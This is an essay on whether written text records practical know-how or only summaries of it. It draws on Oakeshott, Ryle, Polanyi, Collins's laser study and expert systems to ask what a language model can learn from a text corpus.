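# Whether written text records practical know-how or only summaries of it

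## Practical knowledge, technical knowledge and what a text corpus contains

Many soup recipes end with "season to taste". An experienced cook tastes the soup, adds salt or perhaps lemon instead, and stops at the right moment, but a beginner learns only that there is something left to do. The writer could specify the weight of the leeks and the simmering time, but couldn't put the last step into words and had to trust that the reader already knew how to do it.

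Philosophers have long argued over how much of a skill people can put into writing. The question now also matters for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they learn mostly from text. If writing records only what people managed to state, a program that learns from it misses the rest of the skill. But people also write while they work, and what they write may contain traces of skills they never set out to describe. Another view, based on the sociologist Harry Collins's division of unstated knowledge into three kinds, is that the answer depends on the kind.

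### Oakeshott, Ryle and Polanyi

In *Rationalism in Politics* (1947), the British political philosopher Michael Oakeshott argued that every activity, from cookery to government, involves both technical and practical knowledge. Technical knowledge can be formulated in rules, even if no one has yet done so. His examples were the Highway Code for driving, the cookery book for cooking, and the rules of observation and verification for natural science. People can learn technical knowledge from a book, and much of it by heart. Practical knowledge exists only in use, and nobody can formulate it in rules. On Oakeshott's account, people acquire it through apprenticeship to someone who practises the activity all the time, and often they cannot say afterwards what they acquired. For example, a pianist who set out to learn technique also acquires artistry, and a scientist acquires a sense of when the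 technique is leading him astray.

Oakeshott thought practical knowledge was ordinary and widely shared, though not through written doctrine. He also thought that practical and technical knowledge always occur together. He rejected the idea that a doctor learns what to do from technique and how to do it from practice, because diagnosing a patient already takes both. His view that written rules are abridgments of customs and skills is a further claim that needs its own argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Oakeshott* (2016) connects that view with his criticism of ideological politics.

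The philosopher Gilbert Ryle began with a different contrast in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945). "Knowing that" means possessing a truth, such as the distance from Henley to Oxford. "Knowing how" is an ability, which people show by doing the thing well. Ryle imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can. The opponent memorises them and can recite them on demand, but still plays badly because he does not see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Another maxim about when to apply maxims would not help, since he would have to apply that one too, and so on without end.

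Ryle thought people could write down more about a skill than Oakeshott did. He held that it is always possible in principle, if not in practice, to state why a skilled person tends to succeed, and he pointed out that Mrs Beeton, Izaak Walton and Aristotle had extracted the principles of cooking, fishing and reasoning from people who could do these things. But he denied that anyone who has the statement thereby has the skill. Philosophers still dispute this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes a revival of the opposing view, intellectualism, which holds that knowing how to swim is knowing the fact that such-and-such is a way to swim. The obvious objection is that someone could watch a swimmer, be correctly told by the instructor "that is a way in which you could swim too", and still be unable to swim. Some intellectualists answer that this person knows the fact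 but does not grasp it in the practical way that skill requires. The dispute makes little difference to what text can supply, because both sides accept that someone can have a correct statement of how to swim and still be unable to do it.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, wrote the best-known phrase in the subject, "We can know more than we can tell," in *The Tacit Dimension* (reissued in 2009). His paper *Tacit Knowing* (1962) gives the reasoning behind it. A cyclist keeps his balance by coordinating many small muscular acts, yet he may have no idea how he does it, or an entirely wrong idea, and still ride. Polanyi argues that the cyclist attends to the ride as a whole and relies on the muscular acts without attending to them. If he turned his full attention to them, he would wobble. Recognising a face works the same way. The British police of the time kept a slide file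 of 550 facial characteristics from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the likeness served only as one clue among others.

Tacit knowledge, in the broad sense now usual, is knowledge that a person or group acts on without stating it, or without being able to state it. McIntyre, in *The Critique of Scientism*, uses the term to cover both Oakeshott's practical knowledge and Ryle's knowing how, while granting that the two men meant somewhat different things. The differences matter for text:

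- Oakeshott separated what rules can hold from what exists only in use.
- Ryle separated having a truth from having an ability, and left room for someone to write the principles of the ability down.
- Polanyi separated what a person attends to from what the person relies on in the meantime.

On Polanyi's version, someone else may be able to find out what a person cannot tell. He discusses experiments in which psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon came to expect the shock when a "shock syllable" appeared, but they named the wrong syllables when asked which ones these were. A written log of each syllable, shock and reaction would have contained the answer. So a record can contain something that the people who learned it cannot state. This regularity is much simpler than balancing on a bicycle, and Polanyi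 himself thought such studies had touched only a narrow part of what people cannot specify.

### How a model learns from text

A language model begins with pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict the next piece of text. Developers assemble a corpus, which is simply the body of text they will train on, and software cuts it into tokens, each a short word or a fragment of a longer one. The model itself is a very large collection of adjustable numbers. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training program then looks up the token that actually came next and works out a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it:

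penalty = −ln p(actual next token)

If the word after "season to" is "taste", a model that gave "taste" a probability of 0.5 incurs a penalty of about 0.7, and one that gave it 0.01 incurs about 4.6. The training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, then moves on to the next token. Training a large model involves trillions of these predictions.

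A text corpus doesn't label which sentences state a rule and which follow one. Training penalizes prediction errors in the same way whether the next token comes from a grammar book or a fisherman's letter home. To predict a grammar book well, a model has to learn how people explain grammar. To predict a tutor's reply to a wrong answer, it has to reproduce at least some of the choices tutors make, or find a simpler pattern that predicts the reply nearly as well. Experiments are needed to determine which of these happens, and how often.

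The contents of the corpus therefore matter a great deal. It includes the manuals, textbooks and encyclopedias that most people picture when they hear that a machine "learned from books". It also includes forum quarrels, program code with its successive revisions, court judgments, transcripts of hearings and interviews, letters, and a great deal of fiction, in which characters bargain, flatter, apologise and lie to one another without the author explaining how any of it works. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes an eight-terabyte corpus made up only of public domain and openly licensed text, or about two trillion tokens by the usual rule of thumb of four characters of English to a token.

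### Text about a practice and records of practice

Oakeshott remarked that a painter who writes about his art writes only about its technique, because he has already said the rest in his pictures and knows no other way of saying it. If he is right, a reader of books about painting can learn only its technique. Text can record more than technique for judges and programmers, because much of what they produce is itself writing.

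Text about a practice describes or prescribes an activity, as a cookery book or a code of conduct for judges does. A record of practice is writing that people produce while doing the activity. When a tutor teaches fractions to a pupil over a chat service, the saved chat is a record of tutoring. The revision history of a computer program is a record of programming that includes the false starts, repairs and reviewers' complaints.

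Many documents both describe an activity and record someone doing it. For example, a beginner posts broken code on a forum, and an experienced programmer asks two questions, supplies a fix, and adds a general warning about the mistake. The warning describes programming, while the fix and the choice of questions record someone doing it. This overlap would make it hard to sort a whole corpus into the two kinds of text. The nearest existing work is *Organize the Web* (2025), which labels a web corpus of 200 billion tokens by topic and, separately, by format, to distinguish documents on the same subject written in different forms. Format is only a rough guide to whether a text describes an activity or is part of it, and *Organize the Web* notes that some documents do not fit cleanly under any one label.

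Whether a text is a record of a practice or only about it also depends on which practice one has in mind. A cookery book is about cooking, but it is a record of how cookery books are written, and a model could learn to write them from it very well. Records also differ in how much of the activity they capture. The transcript of a chat lesson holds nearly everything that passed between the two people, though not what the tutor thought and deleted. A surgeon's note on an operation is also a record of practice, but it preserves only a trace of what the surgeon did by hand.

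### Presence, extraction and action

Arguments about language models and know-how tend to conflate whether the text contains the know-how, whether a learner can extract it, and whether the learner can then act on it.

Suppose a school keeps ten thousand chats between good mathematics tutors and their pupils. The tutors generally ask to see a pupil's working before correcting a wrong answer, but if the pupil sounds discouraged, they set an easier problem first. No tutor has ever mentioned this exception. The chats still contain the know-how in the sense that a patient analyst could find the pattern in them. A particular learner may miss it, either because few pupils are discouraged or because the learner settles on a cruder pattern that predicts the tutors' behaviour almost as well. A learner who does find it must still notice discouragement in a new pupil mid-conversation and come up with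 a suitable easier problem.

Ryle's chess player has extracted every maxim but cannot use one. Ryle called this "museum-possession" of knowledge, as opposed to "workshop-possession". His example was a man who can recite a list of road distances, including the one from Oxford to Henley, but who cannot work out how far Nettlebed is from Oxford when told how far it is from Henley. A test of whether a model has workshop-possession of the rules of good tutoring must have it teach a pupil, because reciting the rules shows only museum-possession.

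If a learner's only source was text, skilled performance shows that the text contained enough to produce it. Poor performance is much weaker evidence that the text lacked the know-how. The know-how may be missing, or it may be there but too faint for that learner to pick up, or the learner may have picked it up but lack the senses or hands to use it.

### What the skill of current models does not show

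The condition in that argument, that text was the only source, does not hold for the models people use in 2026. After pretraining, developers train a model further in stages called post-training. They pay specialists to write examples of good answers and train the model to imitate them. They ask people to compare pairs of answers and train the model towards the preferred ones. They also let it work by trial and error on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where software can check the result, and reinforce whatever led to a correct one. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training, as heise online reported in *AI Safety Report 2026*.

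When a chatbot tutors well, its skill may come from tutoring chats in the corpus or from examples written by teachers the developer hired. Those examples are also text, but they were written for training, so they are little evidence of what the ordinary written record contains. Human ratings make the source of the skill even harder to identify. A rater's preference for one answer over another shapes the model even if the rater can't explain it, so tacit knowledge can enter a model without anyone writing it down.

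Researchers can get cleaner evidence from a base model, which has only been pretrained. They can also vary only the text and compare the results. They might train two models identically except that one corpus includes the tutoring chats, or give the same model a manual in one trial and a set of real cases in another. Both methods are imperfect. A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions, so a poor result may reflect a badly framed prompt more than missing knowledge. Web pages gathered since the end of 2022 also include a good deal of chatbot output, which brings some effects of human rating back into the corpus.

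## The case that writing keeps only an abridgment of practice

If know-how never got into the text, no experiment on a language model could find it. Oakeshott's *Political Education*, his 1951 inaugural lecture at the London School of Economics, provides the best material for this pessimistic conclusion, arguing from the example of a cookery book.

### Oakeshott's cookery book

Oakeshott argued, for two reasons, that cooking requires more than an ignorant man, some food and a cookery book. First, the book is an abstract of what somebody already knew about cooking, so it is "the stepchild, not the parent of the activity". Second, the reader must already know something before he opens it. The book may help him prepare a dinner, but if it were his only guide he could never begin, because he would not know what to expect from it or how to interpret it.

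A recipe may say to fold beaten egg whites into a batter. A cook who has watched someone do it lifts the batter over the whites with a few slow strokes and stops while some streaks remain. A novice stirs until the mixture is smooth, which knocks the air out. A fuller book would explain folding and warn against overdoing it, but the novice would still have to recognise when to stop.

The history of recipes fits this account. According to *Aguecheek's Beef, Belch's Hiccup*, a book about food and literature in early modern Europe, cooks had passed most recipes to one another by oral demonstration since cooking began. Writing a recipe down meant reducing many operations and sensations to "a minimally adequate set of instructions". These were adequate for someone who could already cook, so the writer had no reason to include what such a reader would do anyway.

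Oakeshott thought science worked the same way. In his view, only someone who is already a scientist can formulate a scientific hypothesis, and the hypothesis can guide research only if scientists keep referring back to the traditions of inquiry it came from. He also treated political ideologies as abridgments of political habits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the general point with the rule "no vehicles in the park", which people can apply only by judging what counts as a vehicle. In *Romanticism in Politics*, a review of Oakeshott's collected essays, Falck writes that without practical knowledge, all rules remain "dead and meaningless".

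Oakeshott was arguing against Rationalism, his name for the belief that technical knowledge is the only knowledge. He found an early version of it in Francis Bacon, who wanted a set of rules for discovering truths about nature. The rules were meant to be ones that anyone could memorize and apply to any subject "as if by machinery", so that a researcher's own intelligence would matter very little. Oakeshott replied that nobody can teach even the rules of a game to an empty mind. Someone who already knows one game learns the rules of another quickly, but a person unfamiliar with rules of any kind would be very hard to teach.

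That reply shows that readers need prior knowledge, but leaves open whether they could have got it from other reading. Oakeshott pictured one man with one book, while a corpus also contains other books that explain folding, thousands of complaints from people whose soufflés collapsed, and the advice that better cooks gave them. A defender of the abridgment view can answer that a collection of summaries is still only summaries. Whether that answer succeeds depends on whether the corpus contains anything besides summaries.

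### What a master imparts

Oakeshott said that practical knowledge "can neither be taught nor learned, but only imparted and acquired". He used "taught" to mean conveyed in words. A master cannot put his judgment or style into words, so a pupil has to pick them up through continuous contact with him.

Oakeshott used the wartime army as evidence in *Rationalism in Education*, an extract from his 1947 essay. He wrote that intelligent civilians learned the technique of command without much difficulty, with booklets such as *Advice to Young Officers* to help them, but always remained at a disadvantage beside the regular officers. This was one man's impression. Regular officers had also spent years doing the job as well as serving under experienced commanders, and either could explain their advantage.

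In the same extract, Oakeshott described technique as the half of knowledge that people can learn from books "when they are used as cribs". A crib is a ready-made translation or answer that a pupil copies to save himself work. Someone can use a book of court judgments as a crib by looking up the ruling he needs. He can also read several hundred judgments in full and gradually come to expect how a judge will treat new facts. Oakeshott's qualification does not cover this second kind of reading.

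Oakeshott's view of written contact between tutor and pupil is less clear. He scorned correspondence courses and thought that professional training by post could supply only technique. But in many such courses the pupil posts work to a tutor, who marks it and sends back comments, and those comments are a record of teaching in the same sense that a tutor's chat is. Oakeshott made no separate argument about these comments and seems to have had the printed lessons in mind.

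### Ryle's regress

Ryle used the example of the chess player as part of a larger argument against what he called intellectualism. McIntyre describes this as the doctrine that people act intelligently only because they first consider propositions about what to do and then act on them.

Suppose the doctrine is true, and a chess player makes an intelligent move. He must first have considered some rule of good play. But people can consider rules well or stupidly. He might have thought of an irrelevant rule, or misjudged how the right one fits the position. So his considering must itself have been intelligent, and by the same doctrine he must have considered a further rule before that, and so on without end. Ryle concluded that no intelligent act could ever begin if the doctrine were true. Since people do play chess intelligently, they must perform some intelligent acts without first considering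 a rule.

A commentary on Oakeshott from the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE) describes the same regress in interpreting rules. A set of rules cannot include its own correct interpretation, because any rules added to explain it would need interpreting too.

Ryle's regress is a strong argument against the idea that skill consists in consulting rules, but a much weaker one against learning from text. It shows that a skilled person has some ability beyond consulting rules, but leaves open whether he acquired it by reading. A language model, for example, can complete a sentence grammatically without looking up a rule from the grammar books in its corpus and then deciding how to apply it, so the regress does not explain whatever the model lacks.

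### The argument in steps

Neither Oakeshott nor Ryle wrote about text corpora. An argument that puts their points together and extends them to all writing would run as follows:

1. People draw formulations, such as rules, recipes and maxims, from a practice that already exists.
2. Only someone who already has some know-how can apply a formulation well.
3. So a formulation does not contain the know-how.
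4. Texts are formulations.
5. So texts do not contain the know-how.

The first two steps are Oakeshott's, and Ryle's regress supports the second. The move to the third is less secure than it looks, because a text might contain something that a reader needs prior ability to extract, just as a printed score contains a tune that only someone who can read music can get from it. But a defender of the argument has a good answer for rules in particular. A beginner who learns to read music can find the tune, whereas a beginner who understands every word of "stop while some streaks remain" has found everything the sentence contains and still lacks the judgment he needs.

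The argument depends mostly on step 4, which is false as it stands. A recipe is a formulation, but a letter in which a mother talks her son out of leaving university is not. She wrote it using whatever she knows about persuading him, and the corpus is full of such writing. Oakeshott's own examples are evidence against step 4. He said that writing a great sonnet takes practical knowledge as well as technique, and a sonnet is a text. If a painter's pictures express what he cannot say in a treatise, a poet's poems presumably do the same, and poems can go in a corpus. Oakeshott's comparison of conduct to a native language is further evidence, since children pick up their language from the talk around them.

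A defender of the argument can narrow step 4 to texts about a practice. The conclusion is then that manuals, cookery books and codes of conduct do not contain the know-how of the people who wrote them, and Oakeshott and Ryle together make a good case for that. To extend the conclusion to records of practice, the defender needs a further reason to think that those records leave out what matters. One possible reason is that many poems show only the lines the poet chose, and none of those he rejected. But some poets kept their drafts, and programmers keep nearly all of theirs. How much a record leaves out therefore varies from one practice to another, and people have to look at the records to find out.

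### The laser builders

The best-known observations on the subject come from Harry Collins's 1974 paper *The TEA Set*. The TEA laser sends an electrical discharge across a tube of carbon dioxide and other gases at atmospheric pressure, whereas earlier carbon dioxide lasers needed low pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the design in 1970, and other laboratories set out to build their own. Collins interviewed scientists in Britain and North America about how they had tried to build the laser, where they had got their information, and whether their lasers worked.

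He found nobody who had built a working laser from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had been in personal contact with people from a laboratory that already had one working, through visits, telephone calls or staff moves. Talking to a well-informed go-between who had never built the laser did not help. Some laboratories had contact with a successful builder and still failed. Scientists could not tell whether they had learned what they needed until they switched the laser on.

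These laser physicists were far better prepared than Oakeshott's ignorant man with his cookery book, yet the written sources were not enough for them. The study is therefore good evidence against the idea that experts can simply write down what other experts need. But the field was small, and Collins observed what laboratories did without assigning some to work from text and others to make visits, so the groups that never arranged a visit may also have tried less hard.

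One missing piece, Collins later explained, was that the wires between the capacitors and the electrodes had to be short, or the discharge would not work properly. A circuit diagram shows which parts connect to which, but not how long the wires are. Someone who copied the layout of a working machine could get short wires without knowing that their length mattered, while someone who worked from the diagram had no reason to keep them short. Once somebody noticed this, anyone could write it down in a sentence, so part of what the articles left out was only temporarily practical knowledge. Other parts were missing because some laboratories saw each other as rivals and answered visitors' questions without volunteering anything more.

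The study also provides little evidence about records of practice. Journal articles on a new laser are formulations in the full sense of step 4, because their writers had finished the work and were summarising it. Collins's builders did not have a log of every failed discharge, or transcripts of the conversations in which one physicist told another what to try next. Much of what passed during the visits and calls was talk, which somebody could have recorded and transcribed. Nobody tested whether a laboratory could have built the laser from such transcripts.

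### What specialists could not tell programmers

A few years later, computer scientists ran into a similar difficulty while building expert systems, programs that reason from hundreds of rules of the form "if these findings are present, draw this conclusion". A "knowledge engineer" obtained the rules by interviewing a specialist. MYCIN, written at Stanford in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics for serious infections, had about 500 rules.

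The interviews were slow and often frustrating. A specialist would confidently state a rule, the engineer would add it to the program and run a case, and the specialist would say the answer was wrong. When the engineer pointed out that the answer followed from the specialist's own rule, the specialist would explain that this patient was an exception, and the next case would bring another. Edward Feigenbaum, one of the founders of the field, called knowledge acquisition its bottleneck. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, argued that the difficulty arises because specialists no longer use rules at all, and when an interviewer presses them for some, they fall back on the ones they learned as beginners.

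That is probably too strong, because stated rules can sometimes match skilled doctors on a narrow task. In a study by Victor Yu and colleagues (1979), eight specialists in infectious diseases judged treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who or what had proposed them. They found 65 per cent of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for five members of the Stanford faculty. But MYCIN applied its rules mechanically, and only after a doctor had examined the patient, decided what the facts were and typed them in. That took clinical judgment, which is roughly where Oakeshott would have expected to find the practical knowledge.

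In the interviews, specialists who could not state an adequate rule in advance could still say when the program had got a particular case wrong and what it should have recommended. This matters more for text than the bottleneck does, because a file of several thousand such corrections would hold a good deal that the specialists had failed to supply when asked for rules.

### Know-how as knowledge of a fact

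The step-by-step argument assumes that know-how differs from knowing a truth that a sentence could express, which not every philosopher accepts. *Ryle & Oakeshott on the “Knowing-How/Knowing-That” Distinction* (2009) sorts opinion into Ryle's view that the two are separate kinds of knowledge, the view that knowing how is a kind of knowing that, and an agnostic view. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended the second view, called intellectualism, in *Knowing How* (2001), the paper that did most to revive it.

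Stanley and Williamson began with grammar. "Hannah knows where to find a bicycle" means that there is some place where Hannah knows she could find one. "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle" has the same structure, so they thought it should have the same sort of meaning: there is some way of riding a bicycle that Hannah knows is a way for her to ride one. They also rejected Ryle's regress. A person leaving a room turns the knob and pushes, acting on his knowledge that this opens the door, but he does not normally consider that proposition first. If people can use knowledge of facts without considering it beforehand, the regress never starts.

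To explain how the pupil can know the relevant fact about swimming and still sink, Stanley and Williamson said that one can grasp the same fact in different ways. A man might see someone in a mirror whose trousers are on fire and not realise that he is looking at himself. When he does realise, he thinks of the same burning trousers as his own, and jumps. Similarly, Hannah knows her fact about cycling under what they called a practical mode of presentation, while someone who has merely heard it does not. They did not define this mode precisely, but they said that a person who thinks of a way of acting under it must have certain complex dispositions to act. John Koethe and other critics objected that this brings back the ability that the theory was meant to explain.

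A single sentence could not supply the practical mode. A reader can learn from "Lean into the turn" which fact to know, but the disposition to lean at the right moment has to come from him, and cyclists get it by riding. Someone who has only read a cycling manual is therefore no better off than the swimming pupil.

The answer is less clear when the skill is writing. If the practical mode consists largely in dispositions, a good letter writer is disposed to put certain words after others in certain circumstances. Pretraining on many letters changes what a model is disposed to write, so it could give the model something like the practical mode even if none of the letters states how to write one. Stanley and Williamson's theory does not show that this happens, but it gives no reason to rule it out, and it explains why ten thousand letters might teach a model to write letters when a manual would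 not.

### Whether anyone can test for unstated knowledge

Knowledge that nobody can state is suspicious. Someone who claims that a cookery book leaves out part of what a cook knows cannot tell a critic what is missing, since on this view nobody can put it into words. The critic may conclude that this is an argument from ignorance, which credits the cook's success to a mysterious extra kind of knowledge only because the defender cannot say what explains it.

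In *The New Conservatism in Britain* (*Partisan Review*, 1957), the philosopher Richard Wollheim used "the Argument from Ignorance" as a name for a family of conservative arguments that liberals cannot know as much as they suppose about what society should be like. He applied it to Oakeshott without accusing him of a fallacy. Wollheim admitted that the label looked odd for a writer who believed in a higher kind of knowledge, but he pointed out that Oakeshott's practical knowledge can never yield a set of beliefs that someone could put into words. He added that this knowledge is always of how to act in a particular country and age, so it could not supply a rival picture of the ideal society.

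The answer to the logician's complaint is that one can show that a text failed to pass on a piece of knowledge without stating that knowledge. One can give the text to capable people and see whether they succeed, then see whether others succeed after spending time with a practitioner. Collins made this kind of comparison, and physicists could see that a laser did not work long before anyone could say why. The test shows only that the text as written was not enough for those readers. What the text left out may still be possible to state, as it was in the case of the short wires.

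Wollheim's own objection is harder to answer. He thought Oakeshott was wrong about politics, where people do think in abstractions and sometimes die for them. Oakeshott could reply that once a revolt against tradition has succeeded, it becomes part of the tradition. Wollheim complained that this reply would prevent any amount of abstract thinking from counting as evidence against Oakeshott. A defender of the cookery-book argument can protect it in the same way. If a man learns to cook from a book, the defender says he must already have known something about cooking, and if he fails, the defender says the book was only an abridgment. Ruling out this defense requires establishing what the learner knows before he opens the book. That is easier with a language model than with a cook, because researchers can choose everything the model reads.

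## The case that written usage carries norms nobody has stated

A woman writing to a friend whose father has just died will not open with news of her holiday, and she will probably not ask for the return of a book. Etiquette manuals give a few rules for condolence letters, but most people who write such letters have never read a manual. They follow norms of order, tone and length that they would struggle to list, and each letter provides a little evidence of those norms.

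The opposing view to the cookery-book argument is that writing is itself a practice and takes practical knowledge, so a corpus shows people following norms as well as describing them. Oakeshott himself supplied much of the material for this view.

### Conduct as a native language

In his essay "The Tower of Babel" (1948), Oakeshott compared a form of moral life in which people act from habit with one in which they consciously apply ideals or rules. He thought people acquire habits of conduct as they acquire their native language, by living among others who already have them. A child does not begin with the rules, and the learning starts on no particular day. In *The Critique of Rationalism and the Defense of Individuality* (2014), the political theorist Chor-yung Cheung adds that the comparison still leaves a place for rules. On Cheung's account, morality has a grammar, but people distil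 it from conduct that already exists.

"Habit" suggests mere repetition, and the philosopher Peter Winch complained that Oakeshott's account would produce only conformity. Williams (2014), in *Oakeshott and the Complex Ecology of the Moral Life*, answers by separating several senses of the word. A soldier's salute is the same every time, but a passenger who habitually gives up his seat on the bus has to consider whether the other person would be glad or insulted. Oakeshott meant habits like the passenger's, and speech is a good comparison because speakers seldom repeat whole sentences and instead fit new ones to the occasion. Oakeshott wrote that custom is "always adaptable and susceptible to the nuance of the situation" (quoted in the blog post *traditions encourage openness*, 2019).

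Oakeshott returned to the comparison in *On Human Conduct* (1975). *Ryle & Oakeshott on the “Knowing-How/Knowing-That” Distinction* quotes a passage in which he says that a person who understands a practice from the inside knows "how to speak it" more than they know its rules.

People talk to a child about things she can see and touch, and they answer when she speaks. A text corpus offers neither advantage, but for grammar this seems to matter less than one might have expected. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), the philosopher Céline Budding reports fairly robust evidence that language models represent grammatical rules. So a program can, to a large extent, learn grammar from writing, and grammar is Oakeshott's own example of knowledge acquired without rules. It does not follow that a program can learn conduct this way, since much of what a child copies there is not speech.

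### Hayek on rules that people cannot state

The economist and political philosopher Friedrich Hayek began "Rules, Perception and Intelligibility" (1962) with the same example, that of small children who use language by rules of grammar and idiom they are unaware of. In a passage that Cheung quotes, Hayek added that such rules govern perception as well as action. A child who speaks grammatically also understands the shades of meaning that other people convey through grammar, and may correct their mistakes.

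Written corrections matter because frequency alone is a poor guide to what people consider wrong. "The bishop ate the trombone" is very rare in English but grammatical, while "He don't know" is common and some readers object to it. A corpus helps to separate unusual usage from improper usage because it includes people's reactions to breaches. Editors mark up drafts, and forum users tell a newcomer that he has been rude, after which he apologises or defends himself. Someone who reads these exchanges can see that a norm exists even if the participants never state it.

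Hayek's other examples included the cyclist and the billiards player, who succeed without working out any mechanics. Cheung objects that although the laws of mechanics explain why the cyclist stays upright, it is unclear in what sense he follows them. The same doubt applies to rules of language, since a person's sentences may fit a linguist's rule perfectly even if that rule played no part in producing them.

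### Judgment conveyed through style

Oakeshott's lecture "Learning and Teaching" (1965) divides what people know into information and judgment. Before anyone can do anything, he said, "information must be partnered by judgment" (quoted in the blog post *Michael Oakeshott on Learning and Teaching*, 2012). Oakeshott thought teachers impart judgment in the way they convey everything else, through tone of voice, gesture, asides and example. He said he first recognised patience, economy and elegance in an army sergeant who taught him gymnastics, and only later in literature and geometrical proofs.

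The pupil learns to notice style. In *Answer came there none*, a review of Oakeshott's essays on education, Moore (1989) quotes Oakeshott's description of a good learner as someone who can detect "the individual intelligence which is at work in every utterance". Oakeshott thought that anyone who fails to detect a man's style has missed "three-quarters of the meaning of his actions and utterances".

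A historian's style gets into text, though a gymnastics sergeant's hardly does. Suppose a historian trusts one medieval chronicle and distrusts another, but never says so. She writes that the trusted chronicler "records" a battle and that the other "claims" it took place, and she uses the doubtful chronicle only where something else supports it. A reader of several of her books may pick up some of her judgment about sources from her choice of verbs, and so be able to predict how she will treat a passage she has not yet discussed.

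The historian need not have intended to teach him this. In *The Definition of a University* (1967), a lecture given in Calgary, Oakeshott said that even a foolish person's random remarks may enlighten a learner, who often picks up from them what the speaker "did not know he was conveying". He also allowed that people learn from books, and from the sky and the sea, although he thought it a bad metaphor to say that these things teach. He gave reading a larger role here than he had earlier, when he insisted on continuous contact with a master.

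Oakeshott would not have extended the point to machines. In the same lecture he said that only human beings can learn, because learning requires an intelligence capable of choice and self-direction, while apes and horses can only be trained to react. He would presumably have said that a language model, too, can only be trained. That is an objection to calling what the model does "learning", but it doesn't affect his claim that utterances convey more than their speakers know, which is the claim that matters for what a corpus contains.

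### Adjective order and the reward for prediction

English speakers say "a big red ball" and hardly ever "a red big ball". Most cannot explain why, though they notice at once when someone gets it wrong. In a hypothetical corpus, "big red" might appear before a noun 20,000 times and "red big" 100 times, a ratio of 200 to 1.

A program has to predict which of the two orders comes next. It pays the usual training penalty, here with logarithms to base 2, which makes the unit the bit. A program ignorant of English word order gives each order a probability of one half, so it pays

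−log₂(1/2) = 1 bit

every time. A program that has learned the ratio gives "big red" a probability of 200/201. It pays about 0.0072 bits whenever "big red" comes up and about 7.65 bits on the rare occasions when "red big" does. Its average penalty is

(200/201 × 0.0072) + (1/201 × 7.65) ≈ 0.045 bits.

Over the whole corpus, the loss is 20,100 bits for the program that hasn't learned the customary order and about 909 bits for the one that has. Training therefore pushes a program towards that order without anyone having to state the rule or mark "red big" as a mistake.

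The program could save all those bits by memorising one phrase, but the norm covers more than that phrase, since English generally puts size before colour. "A minuscule mauve kettle" may not appear in the corpus, and a program that has memorised only "big red" would have to guess the order, which would take about 1 extra bit. A program that has grouped the size words together and the colour words together would do about as well on the kettle as on the ball. Fifty words for size and fifty for colour make 2,500 pairs, most of them rare, so the grouping saves a good deal of memorising. This saving makes training more likely to produce the norm than a list of phrases, but does not guarantee it.

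There is evidence that even simple programs can generalise in this way. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), the linguist Noam Chomsky compared the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse order. Presumably neither had ever occurred in English, so he argued that any statistical model would rule out both on the same grounds, although speakers can tell that the original is grammatical and the reversal is not. The computer scientist Fernando Pereira tested this in *Formal Grammar and Information Theory* (2000). He trained a small statistical model on newspaper text, without giving it any rules of grammar, and had it sort words into 16 classes according to which words tended to follow which. The model gave the grammatical sentence a probability about 200,000 times higher than the reversed one.

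Adjective order is an imperfect example of an unstated norm, because people have stated it. Mark Forsyth, in *The Elements of Eloquence* (2013), gives the order as opinion, size, age, shape, colour, origin, material and purpose. Most speakers had always followed this order without being able to list it. The list is also an abridgment, much as Oakeshott would have predicted. It puts opinion before size, but people say "big bad wolf". Someone choosing between two big balls may also ask for "the *red* big ball", stressing the colour that tells them apart. A learner who had only the list would get these cases wrong, but might get them right after enough exposure to ordinary English. For adjective order, then, usage contains more than the rule people have drawn from it.

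### Davies's three conditions for tacit knowledge

A program that puts adjectives in the right order might still have learned something other than the norm. The philosopher W. V. Quine raised a similar problem for Chomsky's theory of grammar. Many different sets of rules can fit the same behaviour, so the fit alone doesn't show which set guides a speaker. In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies set out conditions that offer a way to tell, and Budding applies them to language models.

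Davies distinguished tacit knowledge of a rule from both explicit knowledge of it and mere conformity to it. An expert system has explicit knowledge, since it stores a rule and retrieves it when needed. Conformity requires only that the behaviour fit the rule. In Budding's example, a network that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs may give answers that fit "pointed ears mean cat" and "slit pupils mean cat" equally well. In Davies's sense, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if something inside it produces the whole range of behaviour the rule describes, but it does not store the rule as a statement. This sense is narrower than the ordinary one and concerns how a system works, regardless of what it can say about itself.

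He set three conditions:

- **Semantic description.** The system's inputs and outputs must stand for something. A prompt about the Eiffel Tower and the answer "Paris" both do.
- **Causal systematicity.** A common mechanism must handle all the inputs that share a pattern of meaning. Every prompt about where the Eiffel Tower is, however worded, should go through the same mechanism. A network that had memorised each prompt and its answer separately would fail.
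- **Syntactic structure.** Inputs that share a meaning must also share some physical property inside the system, which sends them all to the common mechanism. "Syntactic" has nothing to do with grammar here.

Davies thought neural networks of the kind he was discussing could not meet the condition of syntactic structure. They represent a word as a pattern of activity spread over many units, and that pattern changes with context. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs slightly from the one in "a cup of coffee". If the two patterns have no property in common, nothing ensures that both reach the same mechanism, and causal systematicity fails as well.

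Budding replies that similarity is enough. A language model represents words as vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings have vectors that lie close together. She argues that this closeness can replace the identical property that Davies required. A critic could say that she has loosened the definition until language models satisfy it, but her version can be tested. If differently worded prompts reach a common mechanism, altering that mechanism should change the answers to all of them.

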